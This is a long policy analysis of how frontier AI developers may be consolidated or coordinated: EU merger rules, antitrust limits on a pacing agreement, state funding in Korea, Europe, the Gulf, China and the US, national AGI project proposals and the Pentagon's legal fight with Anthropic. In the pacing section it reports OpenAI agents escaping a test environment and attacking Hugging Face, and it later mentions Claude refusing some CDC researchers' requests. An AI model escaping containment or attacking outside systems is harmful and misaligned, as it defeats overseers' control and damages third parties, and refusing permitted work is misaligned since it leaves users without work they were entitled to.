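The European Commission is about to change how it judges the deals it can review. On 30 April 2026 it published draft guidelines, which PYMNTS's *Antitrust Chronicle* calls the most significant rewrite of EU merger control since 2004. Companies could present a "theory of benefit" alongside the usual "theory of harm", an account of how a deal would damage competition. Innovation, resilience and scale would count in the assessment. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, told the European Parliament in early December that the Commission would probably adopt the final version within days, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas "afina" la versión final de las normas* (2026).

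The Commission wants European companies to grow large enough to compete with American and Chinese ones. Sofokleousin.gr's *Πράσινο φως σε μεγάλες συγχωνεύσεις στην ΕΕ* (2026), an article on a Greek news site, notes that in 2019 the Commission blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom that was meant to challenge a Chinese competitor. The guidelines give officials more discretion without changing the law, and courts review the economic judgements officials make only to a limited extent.

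The draft could make some frontier AI deals easier to clear and others harder. Two merging developers could argue that they would no longer have to pay for the same training run twice, which is a real saving if AI resembles a natural monopoly. They would find it harder to show that customers would benefit, because the merger would remove competition that had kept their prices down. Mayer Brown expects the draft's forward-looking market definition to let the Commission look more closely at hiring deals that remove a young competitor. Neither change widens the Commission's jurisdiction, so a future deal like Inflection's could still fall outside it. South Korea has targeted such deals more directly, and PYMNTS reported on 30 November that it was tightening merger oversight of AI talent acquisitions.

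### Agreements to slow down

Rival companies can also coordinate a single decision without merging. If the leading developers agreed on how fast to train new models, they would keep their separate owners, staff and customers but would no longer set their pace independently. In the United States, such an agreement would fall under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Unlike merger control, the Act applies regardless of whether anyone has gained control or how large a purchase is.

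On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. He cited the growing use of AI to improve AI, and an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, describes his proposal as three steps. First, developers would give independent evaluators permanent access to their systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards, such as checks that a model must pass before its developer trains a stronger one. Finally, governments would extend the arrangement worldwide.

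Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which needs no agreement with competitors. The second step raises legal problems because it could include limits on computing capacity, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged this and wrote that this step might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal in themselves, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the choice between these two approaches decisive for an agreement to pace AI development. A promise to slow down together looks like a limit on output, whereas a joint safety programme in which each company still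 sets its own timetable is much easier to defend.

Good intentions offer limited protection to agreements that restrict competition. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that bidding on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the government raised their fees, although higher fees might have improved the defendants' representation. A pacing agreement would be open to the same objection as the engineers' ban, since its premise is that competition makes AI less safe.

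Cooperation that does not affect the pace of development carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they did not share prices, output or plans. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, compares this with sharing AI vulnerabilities, incident reports and defences. Talks about release dates or training investment would carry more risk. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

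### Safety measure or cartel

The case for coordination is that a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors and then have less money for safety. A shared rule removes that disadvantage. Antitrust law also generally assumes that customers benefit when companies produce more and better products, but that assumption is weaker for a product that could seriously harm people who never bought it.

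The company that wants an agreement for safety's sake and the company that wants higher profits would, however, ask for the same thing. Sutton's model of competition on quality shows why. If four equal developers all make their next model 10 percent less capable than they would have, each still has 25 percent of sales. If doubling performance takes a hundredfold increase in compute, the cost of each model falls to

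0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5

of what it would have been. Customers pay the same for weaker models while the developers save half their training costs. If one developer refuses to join, its model is 11 percent better than the others and its share rises to about 31 percent, so the other three have a strong reason to want it bound by the agreement. The example assumes that customers spend the same total whatever the quality, which exaggerates the gain, but it means that a profitable slowdown tells an outsider nothing about the motive.

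Critics of the pacing proposal have focused on what AI developers could gain from it. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Aidan Gomez called it "a cartel by another name". Gomez runs Cohere, a smaller competitor of the companies he was criticising. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let unprofitable developers cut investment without fear of a more aggressive rival, and that costly rules would keep newcomers out. It compares the plan with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which the American government let industries coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also set out to explain how companies could hold safety talks.

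Ferguson objected in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies' position. The rules would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let those companies stop competing with each other.

How far regulation would keep newcomers out depends on which developers it covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI supports, would require audits only of the top developers. An ordinary startup would not pay for audits until it approached the frontier, which is when it would become a new competitor. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. That annual cost is about 1 percent of Anthropic's yearly compute spending at its rate for the first half of 2026. It is also about 36 times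 the reported cost of training DeepSeek's V3, although a smaller developer could presumably find a cheaper evaluator.

Other officials doubted that an exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, said existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said antitrust law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety, so no exemption is needed. Their argument holds for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but it leaves unclear whether developers may agree to train more slowly, the part of Amodei's proposal that would most change the pace of AI development.

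A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei calls regulation the most effective method, since it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate. The demand for an exemption therefore exists partly because there is no such law. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said in September that passing anything in the near term would be difficult.

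### Where the dispute stands

The companies have not all asked for the same protection. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said he did not expect to need one and that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In July, before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would give developers antitrust protection for some cooperation on security threats.

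The Justice Department has been more open than the FTC. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its Antitrust Division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and the department has considered new guidance. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. None of this would bind private plaintiffs, who can sue under the Sherman Act and recover three times their losses.

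AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing in public to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call on the day he published it. But public support for an idea is not necessarily an agreement to act on it, and courts require evidence of an agreement beyond similar behaviour. Lehane's account of private cooperation may be more useful to the plaintiffs than Amodei's essay. They would also have to show harm, which looks difficult after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models within ten days in November.

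In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether coordinated slowdowns need special protection or whether existing law can identify genuine safety cooperation. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for stricter rules and pointed to pauses each company had chosen on its own. Each company can lawfully slow its own work without asking anyone. Anthropic can therefore keep the six weeks it has added before each new training run, provided the delay is not part of an agreement with its competitors.

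## Public money and national champions

Governments can also change the number of AI developers by funding them. A national champion is a company that a government funds or favours so that the country has its own developer. Public money adds a developer when it supports a team that private investors would not have backed. It can also reduce the number of developers if officials decide that one well-funded team has a better chance than four poorly funded ones and push the four to merge.

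### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 South Korea's government launched a contest to build a national foundation model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In August the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by the web company Naver's cloud division, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, LG AI Research and NC AI, which belongs to a video game maker. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists five unsuccessful bidders, including Kakao, KT and Motif Technologies. The ministry planned to drop one team every six months and concentrate its support on the rest.

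Korea's sovereign AI contest eliminated two teams, NC AI and Naver, in January 2026. Naver, an early favourite, had built its entry by fine-tuning existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*, but the rules required teams to train from scratch. Its benchmark scores were good enough to go through, according to DigitalToday. Fine-tuning an open-weight model is a cheap way to make a good product, but Korea would still have relied on foreign companies for the next generation, and the contest was meant to end that reliance.

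The ministry then offered a place to one more team. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined to apply. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) quotes an industry insider who said many companies saw limited returns for the risk. Motif, a startup that had lost in August 2025, took the place.

In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. The table's index scores come from Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Motif's total comes from Han (2026), *Second Round of Dokpamo*, and those of SK Telecom and Upstage come from 이 (2026), *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. LG's total is an estimate from the published averages.

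| Team | Model | Index score | Contest total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | about 69 |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. The index supplied only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so Motif's lead over LG on the index, 47 to 31, was worth four points in the contest. Motif lost nearly that much in the user ratings, where it received 14.1 points against an average of 17.6.

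The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that the ministry credited SK Telecom with large commercial deployments and Upstage with its connection to the web portal Daum. Scoring practical use makes sense if the aim is to spread AI through the economy, but it also favours companies that already have customers and makes it harder for a small research team to stay in. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, but by October only three teams were still in the contest.

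Those three received little computing capacity for so ambitious a target. Six months of chips cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) a team, an official said in 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent more than 200 times as much on compute, even without the capacity that served paying customers. If doubling a model's performance takes a hundredfold increase in compute, a team that trains as efficiently as the leader needs about 70 percent of its compute to reach 95 percent of its performance:

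0.95^6.6 ≈ 0.71

The Korean teams' real disadvantage is smaller than a factor of 200 because they also use their own money and can copy published methods, but it is still large.

### From several teams to one

On the day it eliminated Motif from the contest, the ministry said it was considering a major restructuring because Korean models were so far behind the frontier (Money Today, 2026). Critics had argued that the contest initially spread resources over too many companies. The ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find software vulnerabilities added to the pressure.

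In October the ministry announced a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), starting in March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would pay for training data. The government would invest the money as equity, and the companies would have to match it with private funds. Single companies, consortia and special purpose companies (set up for one project) can apply, according to ifeng's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). The ministry could choose a lead developer as early as February.

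The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that the first plan had been to give the project to the contest's two finalists. But the contest provided about 1,000 chips, and a jump to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry chose an open call. At the same hearing, which the news agency Newspim covered, an opposition lawmaker said that 5 trillion won in public money and 11 trillion won in private money would create a company worth 16 trillion won, possibly with a monopoly privilege. Bae replied that the ministry had not decided on the legal form or the public share.

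The lawmaker's figure shows why officials might prefer a single company. The public money alone would cover about ten weeks of Anthropic's compute at its rate for the first half of 2026. Sixteen trillion won, or about $12 billion, would cover eight months. That is much closer to what a frontier developer spends, but Korea could probably afford only one budget of that size. If several of the contest's teams joined the same special purpose company, the programme would end up merging some of the five developers it originally funded.

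Both tracks continue for now. The ministry expects to choose two finalists from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in February 2027. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the contest will still have a purpose if the frontier project succeeds, because companies and public bodies would use the better model (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae responds that many industries need a cheaper, specialised model more than a giant one. On 2 December parliament passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people (The Korea Times, 2026, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*).

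Companies that lost the contest can still get public money. Kakao and KT, which the ministry rejected in August 2025, lead two of the three groups that will launch a public chatbot service, "AI for all", on 15 December. SK Telecom leads the third. At least half of each group's model use must come from its own Korean-trained models, and at least another 30 percent from models by other Korean companies, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. These quotas guarantee business for several domestic developers, including some that could not win customers from foreign competitors.

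### Shared computing in Europe

The European Union mainly plans to pay for computing capacity that many developers can use. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres for training and running models. It hopes for more than €30 billion in investment, of which up to €10 billion would be public. Only about €1 billion was committed at the launch, and the chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

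Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will build and run the sites. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, and 18 member states will buy access for businesses, startups and universities. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, the only AI developer of the six. Companies that share a data centre can still train competing models, so sharing sites could lower the cost of entry without requiring developers to merge.

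The Commission moved the deadline for gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December. Nobody had bid by 22 October, according to sources in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives a further extension to 30 December for the category in which Spain is competing, and Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) gives 4 February 2027 for medium-sized sites. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said member states had asked for more time to arrange their budgets.

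She also said that an earlier call for expressions of interest had drawn 77 proposals when the Commission expected four or five (Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*). But a bid needs financing, while an expression of interest costs little. Playtech puts the time from selection to operation at about 18 months. If the Commission chooses the winners in early 2027, European developers would have to wait until the second half of 2028 to use the facilities.

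When the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the gigafactories in February 2025, the Commission compared them to a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund jointly because none could easily build its accelerators alone. The gigafactories resemble its shared accelerators. Some supporters of a CERN for AI also want an institution with its own researchers, who would train frontier models for all the member countries. The Commission's Frontier AI Initiative, announced in October 2025, goes partway toward this by bringing companies and researchers together to work on advanced models.

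A full CERN for AI could add a frontier developer in Europe, which has few. It would also recruit from the same small group of engineers as Europe's existing companies and might compete with them for customers. CERN avoids this problem because there is no commercial market for the results of its particle collisions.

### Gulf money in American developers

The Gulf states have bought into foreign developers. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain has agreed to build a large data centre for xAI.

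These deals help existing developers pay for training and give their hosts early access to computing capacity, but they do not create a new frontier developer. Abu Dhabi also funds its own open-weight models, the Falcon series, which have not kept up with the leading models. The Gulf investments give competing developers some of the same shareholders. This probably matters less than Google's stake in Anthropic, since MGX is not a leading developer and loses little when a customer switches between two companies it partly owns.

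The United States keeps influence over the arrangement through export controls. In November 2025 it authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain, and it can refuse further sales.

### China's state investors

Chinese public money supports chipmakers and AI developers. The third phase of the national semiconductor fund started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. City governments subsidise computing by giving startups vouchers for rented capacity. This helps small developers in particular, because computing capacity is scarce in China.

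Local governments also buy shares, often in different companies. In March 2025 state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu backed Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, while Shanghai's state investment company has backed StepFun. Cities compete for taxes, jobs and prestige, so each has a reason to keep its own developer in business. Private companies also fund AI development. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba pays for Qwen from its shopping and cloud businesses.

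In early 2026 at least nine Chinese companies were training large general-purpose models: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. China is therefore a poor example of a state choosing a single champion. Its government could still push some of these companies to combine, especially those partly owned by state funds, and a chip shortage would give it a reason to.

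### American programmes

President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training scientific models. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also announced more than $320 million in funding. The programme pools public data and computers, but the companies remain competitors and none received an exclusive role.

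The federal government has also bought shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants Intel had already been promised. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The stakes it announced that year were in chips and minerals, so none gave it ownership of a frontier developer. A similar stake in a developer would make the government part-owner of a company while it regulated both that company and its competitors.

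Trump announced Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, at the White House in January 2025, but the US government did not put money into it. Its first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. Trump offered political support, including the use of emergency powers to speed up the supply of electricity.

### Public budgets and the frontier

Amazon planned to spend more than $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The table shows how long Amazon would take to spend each programme's budget at $200 billion a year. Conversions from euros and yuan are approximate.

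| Programme | Budget | Time at Amazon's rate |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's chips for three teams, second half of 2026 | $90 million | 4 hours |
| Genesis Mission funding, December 2025 | $320 million | 14 hours |
| South Korea's frontier project | $3.5 billion | 6 days |
| China's AI fund of January 2025 | $8 billion | 2 weeks |
| EU gigafactories, public money only | $12 billion | 3 weeks |
| EU gigafactories, with private money | $35 billion | 9 weeks |

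Amazon's figure also includes warehouses and data centres for ordinary cloud customers, so a government that spent everything on one model would get further than the table suggests. Most of these programmes, however, spread their money over several teams or sites.

The Korean models perform about as well as their budgets would suggest. On 2 December 2026 the models of Upstage, KT, SK Telecom and LG scored between 8 and 14 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66. These scores are not comparable with those from August, because the index has changed. The government claims that "AI for all" reaches 90 percent of the performance of paid foreign services, but an industry source quoted by ITHome said the government should disclose which services and tests it used. In LG's own tests, its newer K-EXAONE 2.5 scored slightly higher than V4.1 Flash, one of DeepSeek's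 lighter models, on three of four measures.

South Korea's strongest result was Motif 3, which ranked tenth in the world in August and first outside the United States and China. The ministry then eliminated the team that built it. Zhipu, which has public shareholders, has come closer to the frontier, and its GLM-5.3 beat K-EXAONE 2.5 on three of four measures in LG's tests. But Zhipu also raised a lot of private money, so its success is weak evidence of what public money can do alone.

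None of these programmes has merged competing frontier developers. South Korea's frontier project is the most likely to bring smaller developers together. The ministry may choose the project's lead developer in February 2027, the same month it names the contest's two finalists.

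## Proposals to merge developers into one national project

South Korea may end up with a single frontier team because it can probably afford only one. The United States has several developers with more money than any public programme, so the argument for merging them is mainly about security and control. Under a national project, one authority would decide what a country's leading AI developers train and when they release it, instead of competing companies deciding separately.

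### What the proposals would combine

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a merged national project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to matter so much to military power that no government would leave it to startups. He predicted that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading developers would merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

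Aschenbrenner suggested a joint venture between AI developers, cloud providers and the government, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The researchers would not necessarily become government employees. By his own account, this would give companies an unusually large role. With nuclear weapons, for example, companies make parts but may never possess a finished weapon. Once the dangerous period had passed, the companies could develop civilian products on their own, as Boeing did when it turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

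In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for their equipment orders, but did not call for merging them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as a sign of growing support for government involvement. It also claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

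*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a more forceful version. In one of its two endings, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain, and to sell OpenBrain most of their computing capacity. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. Earlier in the scenario, in 2026, China centralises its own AI research. In reality, China still had many separate developers early that year.

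One version would combine countries as well as companies. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines whether governments should develop AGI together. One of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought presents the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue. Another note, *AGI and World Government*, explains that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having voted for one, which is why the choice of members would matter.

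Aschenbrenner also wanted to include allies, such as Britain for DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea for their role in chipmaking. He modeled this on the secret 1943 agreement in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic research and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent.

### What the American government could use

Congress has not passed a law for merging AI developers. A president who wanted a single project would have to use powers designed for other purposes or persuade Congress to create new ones.

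The mildest proposal relies on government contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Contracts large enough to make a frontier developer give up its independence would have to rival its commitments to cloud providers, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

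Companies need a security clearance to work on classified projects, which lets the government vet their staff and buildings. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months. But a developer that does no classified work can avoid this vetting. American law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory, and the government would probably need a similar law before it could restrict access to a developer's own research.

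The government could also extend export controls, which already cover advanced chips, to model weights. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export, so strict rules could prevent a developer from using part of its research staff. A national project that offered exemptions would then look attractive to developers, although export controls cannot be used to transfer chips from one American company to another.

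The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders first and allocate scarce materials and facilities. A president could direct new chips to one project and leave competing developers short, without changing who owns those developers. The Act is less suited to changing what a company sells. The rules on priority orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, and a developer could argue that its limits on use are part of those terms.

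The same Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Companies that keep to such an agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Developers could use one to share research or coordinate training without waiting for the antitrust exemption that some of them have asked Congress for.

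Buying shares would give the government less control than it might seem. Its 10 percent stake in Intel came without a board seat, and at Anthropic the founders' single Class F share outvotes all other shareholders combined. Nationalisation would avoid that problem, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of GDP at their peak, or about $100 billion a year today. Anthropic alone was worth about 15 times that annual amount when it listed. The president would also need Congress to authorise the takeover. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from taking over the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution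 had given him the power.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the government threatened or used several of these powers against Anthropic, a frontier developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically, because it could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor change a model after delivery.

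In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not foreseen what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and cut it off, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

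Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo behind it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

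Anthropic stood to lose far more from the designation than from the loss of the contract. It told the court that if the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The government offered no evidence against this estimate. A court order suspended the measures on 26 March, so Anthropic's rising sales in the following months don't show whether it could have withstood them for a year.

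Hegseth did not need to use the Defense Production Act because other developers were available. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon on the day the ban began. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

### Two courts, two laws

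Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. The government had given its reasons in a four-page memo, and it had already dropped its central claim, that Anthropic could access models the Pentagon was using. It also conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

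Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products, because it had not shown which limits he had crossed. The ruling also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully.

A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

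| Issue | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the supplier have to mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No, it showed no sign of planning sabotage | Yes, it could build unwanted limits into Claude |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because contract talks failed |
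| Chance to respond | Too little | Enough |
| Effect | The designation is void | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work |

The judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic had good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law lists the risk that someone might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority read manipulation to include openly training a model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

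In 2025 Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the courts drew different conclusions from this. Lin noted that the agency was using the commercial model and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit counted the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail in a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

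Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still buy Claude. In October, Steptoe noted that the department had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion widely. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

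The September ruling gives the Pentagon more power over developers than the August one took away, at least as long as the Pentagon confines itself to its own purchases. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk too. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military cannot depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. His objection is stronger for weapons that rely on one model than for office software, which the Pentagon can replace.

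Excluding a developer is also a poor way to bring it into a national project, because it cuts the ties between the company and the state. The government soon wanted to restore some of those ties. By April the White House was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. The government had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could have forced Anthropic to cooperate, but it did not carry out the threat, and no court has tested it.

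### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord therefore gives the government no power to stop a training run, inspect a model or combine two companies.

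On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). A president can use such a body to coordinate agencies, but only Congress can give it new authority over companies. As intelligence director, Clayton can warn companies about foreign spies, but he has no power to license or merge AI developers.

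Aschenbrenner had cited the voluntary promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 as a model for how they might agree to merge. The accord is another set of voluntary promises, and there is no sign so far of a merger. But his deadline of 2028 is more than a year away, and he expected the government to move late and then very quickly, as it did with Covid in March 2020.

### The case for one project

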